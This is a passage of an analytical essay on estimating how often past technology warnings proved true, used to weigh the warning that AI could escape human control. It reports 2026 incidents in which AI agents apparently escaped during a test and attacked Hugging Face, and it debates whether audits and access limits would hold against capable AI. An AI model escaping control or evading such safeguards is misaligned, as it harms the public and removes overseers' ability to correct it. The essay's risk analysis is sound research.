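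If the harm would still occur under both substitutions, the text contains two warnings, and the compiler should enter them separately. If it would occur under neither, because it requires both a criminal order and an agent that exceeds it, own action is the better entry, since even the criminal did not choose harm on that scale. An agent cannot exceed an order such as "do all the damage you can", so any harm that results from one is misuse.

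To separate an accident from "own action", the coder should look at what happens after the first failure. A reactor that melts down stays where it is, so a meltdown is an accident. If the technology itself keeps acting or spreading after its operators want it to stop, the entry is "own action", even if a mistake released the technology.

### Substitutes for a technology that makes plans

The warning about loss of control describes systems that form plans, notice when somebody gets in the way and try something else. Before today's AI, no technology did this outside narrow settings such as chess. A guided missile can follow a target that turns, but it can't persuade a technician to leave it switched on. Someone who compiles a list of only technologies that plan in this way will therefore have no past cases. The base rate would be zero true warnings out of zero, which is undefined, not 0%.

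One option is to ignore whether a technology acts by itself and compare AI with every technology. Another is to accept a weaker trait that some past technologies had. The coding sheet's definition of an agency warning includes warnings about technologies that spread or reproduce, such as living organisms, self-copying computer programs and self-copying nanomachines, which people have imagined but never built.

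All three would carry on without their makers. *You can't just unplug superintelligence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses the computer virus as its model for this reason. The ILOVEYOU virus spread because people clicked on attachments even after being warned not to, and nobody has got rid of such programs by pulling a plug. Rogue AI agents could pose a similar problem. In Harvard Magazine's *Treat AI Like a New Species, Harvard Scientist Says*, the AI scientist Joshua Joseph says that to shut one down, somebody would have to trace the harm to the agent, find the hardware it runs on and be able to force the owner to switch it off, possibly in another country.

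| | How it carries on without its makers | How it gets past an obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Organisms | They reproduce wherever they find food or a host | By chance mutation and selection, over generations |
| Computer worms | They copy themselves to machines with the right flaw | Only by methods that the programmer built in |
| Nanomachines, as imagined | They build copies from the materials around them | In the usual version, they don't |
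| AI agents in 2026 | They run for as long as they have computers to run on | By changing the plan in the middle of a task |

The substitutes are weakest in the right-hand column. When bacteria are exposed to an antibiotic, most die and the few that happen to resist it multiply, but they don't work out a way around it. A worm can no longer get in once administrators repair the flaw it exploits, whereas a planner would look for another flaw. *Agency and Agents*, an essay on the 2026 incidents, points out that an AI agent can already take a goal, make a plan and adjust it when it runs into trouble. A record based on germs and worms may therefore make AI look easier to stop than it would be.

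The comparison could also mislead by overstating how easily AI could spread. A bacterium can live on few nutrients and the worms of the 1980s ran on ordinary computers, but the most capable AI models need large numbers of expensive chips. This should make it harder for them to spread unnoticed, at least until somebody finds a way to run them on cheaper machines.

Animals and people do pursue goals despite resistance. Joseph compares living with AI agents to domesticating animals, though he warns that the harm might come from swarms of agents that are each fairly harmless. But warnings about wolves or mutinous soldiers are not warnings about technology, so including them changes the reference class.

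Not everybody agrees that AI agents, unlike the substitutes, act by themselves. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* finds little evidence that the agents behind the Hugging Face attack acted of their own volition. *Walter Mitty Effects in AI Incident* describes two extreme readings of the same attack, as the first outbreak of a machine civilisation and as an ordinary security failure involving badly isolated software and exposed passwords. A coder can leave the question of volition open, because the entry depends on whether the makers chose what the technology did and whether they could stop it. Even a worm, which has no volition, can do things its makers did not choose and cannot stop.

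### The dispute over "normal technology"

Some people think AI should not be compared with things that escape human control. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor group it with electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform the world, but as a tool that people and organisations control.

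Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's abilities may keep growing indefinitely. They deny that this must give AI power, because people decide what a system has access to. A robot sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips, but its owners would then shut it down and redesign it, long before anyone trusted it with important decisions. Organisations can also audit and monitor systems, install automatic cut-offs, and give each system only the access its task requires.

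They also argue that big changes take time. For nearly forty years after Edison's first central power station, electric dynamos did little for productivity, because factory owners had to redesign their factories to benefit. In a 2026 interview, Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan made the same comparison and said AI's effects would unfold over decades.

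The history of dynamos is good evidence about how fast businesses adopt a new technology but poor evidence about control, because no dynamo could stop people from switching it off. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, also criticises the inference that AI belongs with past technologies because effects arrive gradually. The argument about access is stronger, since it would hold even if AI had nothing in common with electricity.

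The AI Futures Project, a group known for the AI 2027 scenario, rejects the comparison altogether. Its paper *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that within two to ten years AI will start improving itself and become far more capable than the people trying to control it. Its members think that audits and access limits are useful early on and buy time, but would fail against a much more capable opponent. Similarly, good passwords protect a firm from most hackers, but an intelligence agency also has to make sure that its own staff aren't working for the enemy.

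The AI Futures Project also doubts that caution will slow AI down, because the boldest users determine how fast it spreads. Hospitals may take years to approve an official AI tool, but one study found that 76% of doctors were already using ChatGPT in clinical decisions.

Much of this disagreement is about what AI will become, and how soon. In November 2025 members of both camps published a joint essay in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrives, which they define as AI that can do virtually everything people can, just as well but faster and cheaper. They also agreed that AI would not be a normal technology if somebody developed and deployed such systems within a decade.

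So anyone who puts AI in the same class as electricity, or refuses to, is relying on a forecast. Someone compiling past warnings to compare doesn't have to take sides, because the loss-of-control warning is about harm from AI's own actions, even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right and the warning is false.

Each side should gain support from different observations:

| Favours "people stay in control" | Favours "people may lose control" |
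|---|---|
| Misbehaviour keeps coming to light while the harm is small | People discover misbehaviour only after it has done great harm |
| Known precautions work wherever companies use them | Agents get past precautions that companies had applied properly |
| Automating AI research speeds it up only moderately | AI systems improve their successors with little human help, and abilities jump |

On the last row, Narayanan and Kapoor concede in a footnote to the joint essay that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. A commenter in *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* reports that Narayanan would also change his view significantly if a fairly general personal assistant worked straight out of the box in 2025 or 2026. This report is secondhand, and "fairly general" is vague enough that the two sides could disagree about whether such an assistant exists yet.

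In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* (September 2026), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that known methods of control would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. They also think the year's incidents support their "continuity hypothesis", since the misbehaviour became public while the agents were far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding their traces. But they admit they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, underestimated how fast AI could improve at hacking, and paid too little attention to dangers that arise while companies develop and test a system.

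The admission about testing is serious because their argument about access relies on tests to keep unreliable systems away from anything important, and OpenAI's agents got out during a test. The evidence for the continuity hypothesis is also incomplete, since an agent that hid its traces well would not appear in the record. However, an attack on a company that had skipped known precautions can't show that those precautions fail.

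People who fear a loss of control interpret the incidents differently. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell as saying that significant loss-of-control events are already happening and could easily occur in financial markets too. The two sides agree more about what to do next. Narayanan and Kapoor now call the control of AI agents an unsolved problem that needs urgent investment, though they still expect money spent on control to achieve more than money spent on alignment.

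### Three technologies that spread by themselves

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Another biologist, Robert Pollack, phoned him to object that the bacteria might escape and infect people. Berg postponed the experiment. In 1974 he and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off on certain experiments with recombinant DNA, including any that put genes from tumour viruses into bacteria. They feared that the altered bacteria might spread among people, with unpredictable effects.

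About 140 people, most of them scientists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. They agreed to resume most recombinant DNA research under precautions that grew stricter with the estimated risk. One precaution was to use weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside a laboratory. The US government issued guidelines the next year.

If those guidelines had stayed in force, nobody could say whether they had prevented an epidemic. But the government began relaxing them within a few years, after tests suggested that the danger was much smaller than people had feared. In one set of tests, DNA from a mouse tumour virus was far less infectious inside bacteria than the virus itself. Laboratories have since done huge numbers of the kinds of experiment that Berg's group wanted to postpone, with no known outbreak. The warning therefore counts as false, although the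 group had claimed only that the danger might be real and had asked for time to find out.

The nanomachine warning comes from *Engines of Creation* (1986), a book by the American engineer Eric Drexler. He expected people to build machines the size of large molecules that could assemble almost anything, including copies of themselves. If one such machine takes 1,000 seconds to make a copy, and every copy does the same, the number doubles 36 times in ten hours:

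2³⁶ ≈ 69 billion machines.

Drexler calculated that self-copying machines would outweigh the Earth in less than two days if they didn't run out of materials first. Machines that escaped and fed on living things could reduce the biosphere to dust, a danger that became known as "grey goo". In 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, repeated the warning in a magazine essay and wrote that the crucial breakthrough was quite likely within twenty years.

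Nobody has built a runaway swarm of self-copying machines, and the chemist Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate, argued that the machines could never work as Drexler described, partly because atoms would stick to whatever was moving them. In 2004 Drexler himself co-wrote a paper arguing that nanoscale factories would not need free-roaming machines that copy themselves, so somebody would have to build a runaway swarm deliberately.

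Joy's forecast about the breakthrough failed, but nobody has been able to test his warning about what the nanomachines would do, so the verdict on the warning is undetermined. Leaving every such case out of a base rate makes warnings look more reliable than they are, because a warning can fail when the technology never arrives. The AI warning could fail in this way if AI never becomes capable enough to escape control. It is safer to calculate the rate twice, once without the nanomachine warning and once with it counted as false.

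In 1983 Fred Cohen, a graduate student at the University of Southern California, tested a program that spread by inserting copies of itself into other programs. In each of five trials on a university computer, it gave him full control of the system in less than an hour. The administrators then refused to allow more experiments. In a paper the next year, Cohen called such programs viruses and proved that no program can reliably detect all of them. He also warned that a virus that spread to computers around the world could stop most computer use for a significant period.

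Cohen's paper contains two warnings under the two-substitution test. One is that attackers will use viruses, which is misuse. The other is that self-copying programs can spread beyond the control of whoever releases them, whatever that person intended.

A worm released on 2 November 1988 confirmed the warning about spread. Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) recounts how Robert Tappan Morris, a Cornell graduate student, meant it only to measure the size of the network. An error in his code made it multiply so fast that machines ground to a halt. It reached about 6,000 computers, roughly a tenth of the internet. Morris briefly considered sending out a second worm to neutralise the first, but realised he had lost control. Azhar (2026), in *AI doesn’t need a mind to run amok*, adds that some institutions disconnected themselves from the network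 for days.

No worm or virus has ever stopped most of the world's computers, so Cohen's more extreme claim has not come true.

### Bombing from the air

Between the world wars, many politicians believed that aircraft would destroy civilisation. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, a sceptical history of such fears, quotes speeches from a 1932 disarmament debate in the British parliament. Clement Attlee, then a Labour MP, said that "unless air warfare is restrained, civilisation will be wiped out", and wanted international control of civil aviation. Stanley Baldwin, a former prime minister, predicted that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, and that air power would do more than any other force to cause this.

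Air raids in the Second World War killed some 60,000 civilians in Britain and several hundred thousand people each in Germany and Japan. But in 1937 British planners had expected about 600,000 deaths in Britain in the first two months. Palladium estimates that new weapons such as tanks and aircraft caused less than a tenth of all deaths in the war, and notes that Tokyo, Hiroshima and Nagasaki regained their earlier populations within about a decade.

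The milder warning, that bombers would kill large numbers of civilians in their cities, was correct, but Baldwin and Attlee were wrong that bombing would end civilisation. Defenders of their claim could say that the air forces in Europe didn't use poison gas, which people had feared most, perhaps because each side expected the other to retaliate. This restraint may well have saved many lives, but Baldwin and Attlee had warned about bombing in general, and there was a great deal of it.

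| Warning | Builder | Novel | Irreversible | Route to harm | Time horizon | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bacteria with recombinant DNA may escape and spread disease (1974) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Own action | Within 20 years | False |
| Self-copying nanomachines could consume the living world (1986) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Own action | Within 20 years | Undetermined |
| Self-copying programs will spread out of control and disable computers (1984) | Yes | Yes | No | Own action | Within 20 years | True |
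| Bombing from the air will end civilisation (1932) | No | Yes | Yes | Misuse | Within 20 years | False |

Some of the time horizons are partly guesswork. Drexler gave no firm date, so the entry for nanomachines uses Joy's date. Berg and his colleagues gave no date either, but the experiments that worried them were about to begin. Baldwin said few of his colleagues would live to see another great war, but he expected the young men of 1932 to fight it, which puts it within about twenty years.

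The warnings about recombinant DNA and nanomachines match the AI loss-of-control warning on all five features. The warning about self-copying programs differs from it only in that people could clean and restart the infected computers. The warnings about air bombing and nuclear war are a closer match for the claim that people will use AI to carry out biological attacks. The air bombing warning differs from that claim only in who gave the warning.

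## How soon the harm is expected

A warning can involve three dates: when the technology will exist, when the harm will follow, and when people must act to prevent it. People often confuse them. In March 2023, thousands of people signed an open letter asking AI companies to stop training their most powerful models for six months. They wanted action at once but did not predict a disaster within six months, so the letter wasn't a false alarm just because none came. Later that year, Geoffrey Hinton guessed that AI would become smarter than people within 5 to 20 years. His guess was about when the technology would exist, and nobody can call it wrong before 2043.

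Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* (November 2026) divides AI forecasts more finely. Among other dates, it separates the arrival of a capability, its first effects on the physical world, a visible takeover by AI, and the point of no return, after which human decisions no longer change the outcome. The point of no return could come well before any visible harm, so someone can call for action now and still expect the harm years later.

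The time horizon on the coding sheet is the date of the harm. If a warning gives a date only for the technology, the coder can use that date but should mark it as a substitute.

### Two ways for a warning to fail

If a harm can't happen without the technology, its probability has two factors:

P(harm by a date) = P(technology arrives by then) × P(harm by then, if the technology arrives by then).

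Suppose a technology has a 60% chance of arriving by 2046 and, if it does, a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by that year. The chance of a catastrophe by 2046 is then 6%. Both probabilities would be lower for 2036, perhaps 30% and 5%, because the technology would have less time to arrive and then less time to do damage. The chance of a catastrophe by 2036 would then be 1.5%.

Two people can agree on the overall risk of disaster from a technology but disagree about the probabilities behind it. Suppose one thinks the technology has a 10% chance of arriving and a 50% chance of causing disaster if it does, while the other thinks the chances are 50% and 10%. Multiplying the two probabilities gives both people a risk of 5%. If the technology then arrives, the first person's estimate rises to 50% and the second person's to 10%.

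Some past warnings failed because the technology did not arrive, and others because it arrived but did not cause the predicted harm. The Large Hadron Collider, for example, started up and made no black hole. Self-copying nanomachines have not been built so far. The warning about them is useful evidence about how often predicted inventions appear, but it offers little evidence about the danger of a technology that already exists.

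How to use a base rate depends on whether it includes technologies that never arrived. Suppose someone finds ten past warnings. In four cases the technology never arrived, and three of the other six warnings proved true. The rate is 30% if the four count as failures and 50% if they are left out. The 50% estimates the chance that a warning proves true if the technology arrives, so it still needs to be multiplied by the chance that the new technology arrives. If that chance is 80%, the result is 40%. Multiplying the 30% by 80% gives 24%, but this counts the doubt about arrival twice because the 30% already includes it.

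The first factor is close to 1 for at least the milder versions of the misuse and displacement claims about AI, because attackers and employers are using AI now. The loss-of-control claim still depends on both factors, because the systems that Bengio and colleagues assessed in February 2026 could not permanently escape control.

### Where to put the cut-off

The best reason to record the time horizon is that near and distant warnings can fail for different reasons. Someone who expects harm within a few years is usually describing a technology that exists or nearly does. Someone who warns about the next century has to predict more steps correctly, and people have more time to prevent the harm.

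A twenty-year limit is a compromise between a ten-year limit, which would exclude many warnings about technologies still in development, and a fifty-year limit, which would put almost every warning in the same group. A compiler can check whether a limit of ten or thirty years would give a different rate.

Warnings with near dates can also be judged sooner. Suppose 40 warnings were made fifteen years ago, 20 of harm within ten years and 20 of harm within sixty. Two of the near warnings came true, and 8 of the distant ones eventually will, but none of the distant harms has happened yet. A compiler who counts only settled cases finds that 2 of 20 warnings were true, or 10%, while the final rate will be 10 of 40, or 25%. If distant warnings were less reliable than near ones, counting only settled cases would overstate the final rate instead.

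AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) shows the pattern on a small scale. The site tracks 11 public forecasts about AI, and by September 2026 it had settled five, all due by the end of 2025. Only the forecast that AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad had come true, which the site reports as a rate of 20%. It lists three of the six open forecasts as on track, and if those three come true before any other forecast is settled, the rate will rise to 50%. Both percentages are weak evidence because there are only 11 forecasts, and most of them are about what AI will be able to do.

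Someone compiling past warnings can reduce the problem by using only those old enough that even the distant dates they gave have passed. If that leaves too few cases, the next best option is to publish the number of open cases beside the rate.

### Forecasts for advanced AI in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives separate forecasts for whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive and when. The institute surveyed AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) in April and May 2026. It defined AGI as AI that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists.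 If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters gave the same 80% chance and a median date of 2047.

The 50% chance of AGI by 2050 applies only if AGI arrives this century, so the overall chance by 2050 is roughly 80% × 50% = 40%. For 2046, a straight line between the experts' dates gives about 41%, and 80% of that is about a third. This is a rough figure because it combines the medians of separate questions.

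The AI Futures Project expects much faster progress. It forecasts when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning AI that a leading AI company would keep using to write software even if the alternative to giving it up were laying off all its human software engineers. In April, the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead shortened their forecasts slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). They estimated that events were moving at 70–90% of the speed in their AI 2027 scenario, and that the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027 at a pace of 75%. Their dates assume that progress is as fast as is technically feasible and that no government slows it.

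In November 2026, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), METR estimates that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. In August, even the most aggressive version of Lifland, Halstead and colleagues' model gave less than a 4% chance to an AI-driven speed-up that large by November. They now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher", which could replace a company's entire human research staff, to arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows progress. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

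Outsiders can't easily check the evidence behind this change. METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's investigators found most informative, and that much of the redacted material could plausibly be interpreted in more than one way. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warn that their modelling may contain errors, though they doubt that any would change the main conclusions. Mowshowitz thinks the move towards shorter timelines is right, but he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worries that some people are overreacting. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the chance of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 at a little under 30%, about double its author's previous estimate.

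A limit of 20 years from 2026 ends in 2046:

| Forecast | Milestone | Central date | By 2046? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AGI | 2050, if it arrives before 2100 | No |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AGI | 2047, if it arrives before 2100 | No |
| AI Futures Project, April | Automated coder | Mid-2028 to mid-2030 | Yes |
| AI Futures Project, August | Automated coder | Slightly earlier than in April | Yes |
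| AI Futures Project, November | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | Yes |
| International AI Safety Report, February | None | Not stated | Not stated |

An automated coder is a much less demanding milestone than the institute's AGI. The International AI Safety Report describes anything from a plateau to a sharp acceleration by 2030 as plausible, which doesn't settle the entry either way. The institute's superforecasters miss the limit by one year, and a 25-year limit would include both of the institute's groups.

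A forecaster's assumptions can also move a predicted date across the limit. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that the AI Futures Project's model is extremely sensitive to one of its 33 parameters, which controls whether the length of task that AI can handle grows faster than exponentially. Changing that parameter could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

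Taking the time horizon from the people who give the warning avoids this problem, since the sheet describes their claim. The entry for loss of control therefore stays "within 20 years" even if the compiler thinks they are wrong. The panel's forecast belongs in the first factor of the formula.

It isn't obvious whose forecast to use. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters had expected much slower progress than occurred, AI experts somewhat slower, and company leaders slightly faster. The institute's own survey is further evidence that experts underestimate the pace. Its median expert expected that by the end of 2026 AI would manage software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with 80% success. By 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR had measured a model at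 3 hours and 6 minutes. This is a good reason to make the panel's dates earlier, though an 18-month record can't show who is right about the next 20 years.

People argue over this choice more than its effect on the final risk warrants. If the panel's figure of one third is too low, correcting it could at most triple the final risk, because the figure can't exceed 100%. But estimates of the chance of catastrophe once such AI exists can easily differ by a factor of 100.

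### The year 2000 computer fault

Everyone knew when the year 2000 fault would start causing trouble, because unrepaired programs would read "00" as 1900. The computers already existed, so the first factor was 1. In 1993 the computer consultant Peter de Jager warned in the trade newspaper *Computerworld* that hardly any companies had begun the repairs. Companies had to start years ahead because programmers needed to search through huge amounts of old code. Common estimates put the worldwide cost of the repairs at $300 billion or more.

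The best evidence that people overreacted is that Italy, Russia and South Korea spent relatively little, and many American schools and small firms were unprepared, yet few of them suffered serious failures. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because some of those countries depended less on old custom-built software, and latecomers could install corrected programs that suppliers had already developed for other customers. Organisations also tended to repair their most important systems first, so the systems they left alone could fail without much harm.

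Direct evidence also shows that the fault was real. Engineers who set clocks forward in tests saw programs fail. In 2000 a hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 of them received wrong estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. So the milder warning, that unrepaired programs would make harmful errors, was true. The stronger warning, that the fault would disrupt essential services around the world, can't be confirmed or ruled out, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the repairs.

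The AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027 could end up in the same position. It applies only if nobody deliberately slows AI down, so if governments or companies do slow it down and nothing terrible happens, a compiler won't be able to mark warnings based on the forecast as false.

### Fleming's warning about penicillin

Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, warned about its careless use in his Nobel lecture in December 1945. He said it was easy to make microbes resistant in the laboratory by exposing them to doses too small to kill them, and that this had occasionally happened in the body. He imagined a man who buys penicillin for a sore throat and takes too little. The surviving streptococci become resistant and infect the man's wife, and penicillin can no longer save her.

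Resistance soon spread, though not quite as he described. At one London hospital, the share of *Staphylococcus* infections that resisted penicillin rose from about 14% in 1946 to 59% in 1948. The main cause was heavy use in hospitals, which favored strains that could already destroy the drug. The streptococcus that commonly causes sore throats still responds to penicillin. But his central claim was right, and researchers estimate that antibiotic-resistant bacteria directly caused about 1.27 million deaths in 2019.

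Fleming gave no date, but "within 20 years" is a reasonable entry because he was talking about a drug that was already coming into general use and a process he could already see. The coder shouldn't base the entry on how quickly resistance actually spread, since the coding would then depend on the outcome. Bacteria resistant to sulfa drugs, an earlier treatment, were already spreading during the war, so the harm was not new.

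### Carbon dioxide and warming

In 1956 the physicist Gilbert Plass calculated that carbon dioxide from burning fuel would warm the world by about 1.1 °C per century. In 1965 scientific advisers told President Johnson that the gas might cause marked changes in climate by 2000. A US National Academy of Sciences panel led by the meteorologist Jule Charney estimated in 1979 that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by about 3 °C, give or take 1.5 °C. The foreword to its report warned that a "wait-and-see policy may mean waiting until it is too late", because the oceans would delay the warming.

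The world is now about 1 °C warmer than in the 1950s, so warming has been faster than Plass calculated, and much of the extra carbon dioxide will stay in the air for centuries. But anyone who checked his forecast in 1975 might have called it a failure. The Northern Hemisphere had cooled slightly since the 1940s, and some newspapers were reporting fears of a new ice age.

| Warning | Builder | Novel | Irreversible | Route to harm | Time horizon | Verdict |
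|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The year 2000 fault will disrupt essential services worldwide (1993) | Yes | Yes | No | Accident | Within 20 years | Undetermined |
| Careless use of penicillin will breed resistant bacteria (1945) | Yes | No | Yes | Side effect | Within 20 years | True |
| Carbon dioxide from fuel will warm the planet (1950s to 1979) | No | Yes | Yes | Side effect | Later | True |

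These three warnings complete an illustrative set of fourteen. Only the warnings about carbon dioxide and the ozone layer were about harm far in the future, and both were correct. Two cases are weak evidence, and these two may be in the set partly because the harm has already appeared. A warning from the same decades about distant harm that has not yet appeared would be much less famous.

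## Calculating the rate for each subset, with a worked example

Calculating a base rate takes only one division. Most of the work, and nearly all of the room for bias, comes before it, so the order of the steps matters:

1. Fix the profile of the AI warning, and write down which entries a past case must share.
2. Code every case on the list, including those that look irrelevant.
3. Choose a rule for undetermined cases: leave them out, count them as true, or count them as false.
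4. Filter the list, keeping only the cases that share the chosen entries.
5. Divide the true warnings by all the warnings that are left, and calculate an interval around the result.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 for every other filter that a reasonable person could defend.
7. Report the whole range of results, with the number of cases behind each.

Coding every case stops the compiler from picking out the promising ones by instinct instead of by a written rule. Ideally, two people would code the list separately, without seeing the verdicts, and publish how often they disagreed. In practice, an educated coder will already know some of the verdicts, such as the one on leaded petrol.

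The compiler has to choose the rule for undetermined cases before calculating the rate, because afterwards they can see which rule gives the result they prefer. The safest choice is to apply all three rules and report all three results.

### How many subsets there are

The possible subsets are easier to count if each feature is a yes-or-no question. Does the warning come from a builder? Is the harm new? Is it irreversible? Does the technology act by itself? Is the harm due within 20 years? These five questions allow 2⁵ = 32 different profiles.

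Mazur judged 31 warnings, so his list would average less than one case for each of the 32 profiles. Hansen and Tickner's 88 cases would average fewer than three. Cases are also spread unevenly. The fourteen past warnings about technologies from alternating current to nanomachines fall into only nine profiles.

A compiler who insists on an exact match will therefore usually find at most two cases. Ignoring some of the features allows more matches. But if the compiler can require a "yes", require a "no", or ignore the feature for each of the five features, there are 3⁵ = 243 possible subsets. (The earlier figure of 405 is higher because it counts the four routes to harm separately.) Nobody could defend all 243 as a fair match for the AI warning, so the sixth step covers only the defensible ones.

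### Intervals for small samples

A rate from a few cases may be far from the long-run rate, which is the rate a much longer list would give. A 95% interval is a range calculated by a method that would include the long-run rate about 95 times in 100 if the cases were a random sample.

The usual textbook formula is *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the observed rate and *n* the number of cases. It fails for small subsets. If both of two warnings proved true, then *p* = 1, the square root is zero, and the interval runs from 100% to 100%, which wrongly implies that the rate is certain. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) shows that the formula is unreliable even with more cases and a true rate of a half. With 12 cases, its "95%" interval contains the true rate only 85% of the time. With 17 cases it reaches 95%, but with 18 it drops to 90%.

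For small samples, Brown and colleagues recommend either of two other intervals. One is the Wilson interval, which for *x* true warnings out of *n* is:

(*x* + 1.92 ± 1.96 × √(*x*(*n* − *x*)/*n* + 0.96)) / (*n* + 3.84)

For Mazur's 18 valid warnings out of 31, a rate of 58%, the interval is (19.92 ± 5.72)/34.84, or about 41% to 74%. For two true warnings out of two, the interval is 34% to 100%, which represents the evidence from two cases more fairly than the rate of 100% alone.

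The other recommended method, the Jeffreys interval, needs software or a printed table and gives nearly the same result here. For 6 true warnings out of 12, the Wilson interval is 25% to 75% and the Jeffreys interval is 24% to 76%.

Estimating a rate near 50% to within ten percentage points either way takes about 93 cases, which is more than either published list contains before any filtering.

The interval also accounts only for random sampling error. Neither published list is a random sample of past warnings, so the real uncertainty is wider than the interval, and no formula can calculate how much wider.

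### Filtering the 88 alleged false alarms

Nobody has coded either published list on all five features, but the titles in Hansen and Tickner's list are enough for a rough filter. Suppose a compiler keeps only harms that spread worldwide and come from something nobody can take back after its release. Three entries clearly qualify: ozone layer destruction and global warming, which Hansen and Tickner class as real risks, and genetically modified organisms, which they class as undecided.

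Another compiler might include long-lasting chemicals because they also travel around the world and remain in the environment, which would add five entries. Hansen and Tickner list DDT, dioxin and PCBs (oils once common in electrical equipment) as real risks, and PBBs (a group of flame retardants) and Teflon as undecided.

| Filter | Undecided cases left out | Counted as true | Counted as false |
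|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone, warming, modified organisms | 2 of 2 (100%) | 3 of 3 (100%) | 2 of 3 (67%) |
| The same, plus five persistent chemicals | 5 of 5 (100%) | 8 of 8 (100%) | 5 of 8 (63%) |

Adding the chemicals nearly triples the number of cases but changes the rate by at most four percentage points. It narrows the interval in the last column from 21–94% to 31–86%.

The figures of 100% are less impressive than they look, because Hansen and Tickner's test is so strict that only four of the 88 cases count as false alarms. One of the four, the swine flu alarm of 1976, was about a disease that could have spread worldwide, but none was about something that people release and cannot recall, so the list had no false alarm that could meet this filter's criteria.

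The same three rules give very different rates for the whole list when the 56 cases that are neither real risks nor false positives count as undetermined. Leaving them out gives 28 true warnings out of 32, or 88%. Counting them as true gives 95%, and counting them as false gives 32%. The published rate of about a third is therefore the lowest of the three. It may still be the best for some purposes, because a few of the 56, such as the claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism, should be counted as false.

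The list can also count one hazard several times. Besides dioxin, it has entries for Agent Orange, a herbicide that contained dioxin, and Times Beach, a Missouri town that people had to abandon because of dioxin. A compiler who included both would raise the rate from 63% to 70% without adding new information about how often warnings come true.

### The fourteen-case set

The fourteen past warnings are fully coded, so they can be used to show the whole procedure. They were hand-picked to illustrate the features, so the rates below are a demonstration and not an estimate. The set contains six true warnings and six false ones because of which cases were chosen, so that split can't be used to estimate how often warnings come true in general.

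The target here is the warning that AI will escape control with catastrophic results. Its profile is "yes" for builder, novel and irreversible, "own action" for the route to harm, and "within 20 years" for the time horizon. The "Matches" column shows how many of those five entries each past warning shares.

| Warning | Builder | Novel | Irreversible | Route to harm | Within 20 years | Matches | Verdict |
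|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA (1974) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Own action | Yes | 5 | False |
| Self-copying nanomachines (1986) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Own action | Yes | 5 | Undetermined |
| Nuclear arms race (1945) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Misuse | Yes | 4 | True |
| Burning atmosphere (1940s) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Accident | Yes | 4 | False |
| Self-copying programs (1984) | Yes | Yes | No | Own action | Yes | 4 | True |
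| Leaded petrol (1925) | No | Yes | Yes | Side effect | Yes | 3 | True |
| Collider black hole (2008) | No | Yes | Yes | Accident | Yes | 3 | False |
| Bombing from the air (1932) | No | Yes | Yes | Misuse | Yes | 3 | False |
| Year 2000 fault (1993) | Yes | Yes | No | Accident | Yes | 3 | Undetermined |
| Penicillin resistance (1945) | Yes | No | Yes | Side effect | Yes | 3 | True |
| Alternating current (1889) | Yes | No | No | Accident | Yes | 2 | False |
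| Railway madness (1860s) | No | Yes | No | Side effect | Yes | 2 | False |
| Ozone layer (1974) | No | Yes | Yes | Side effect | No | 2 | True |
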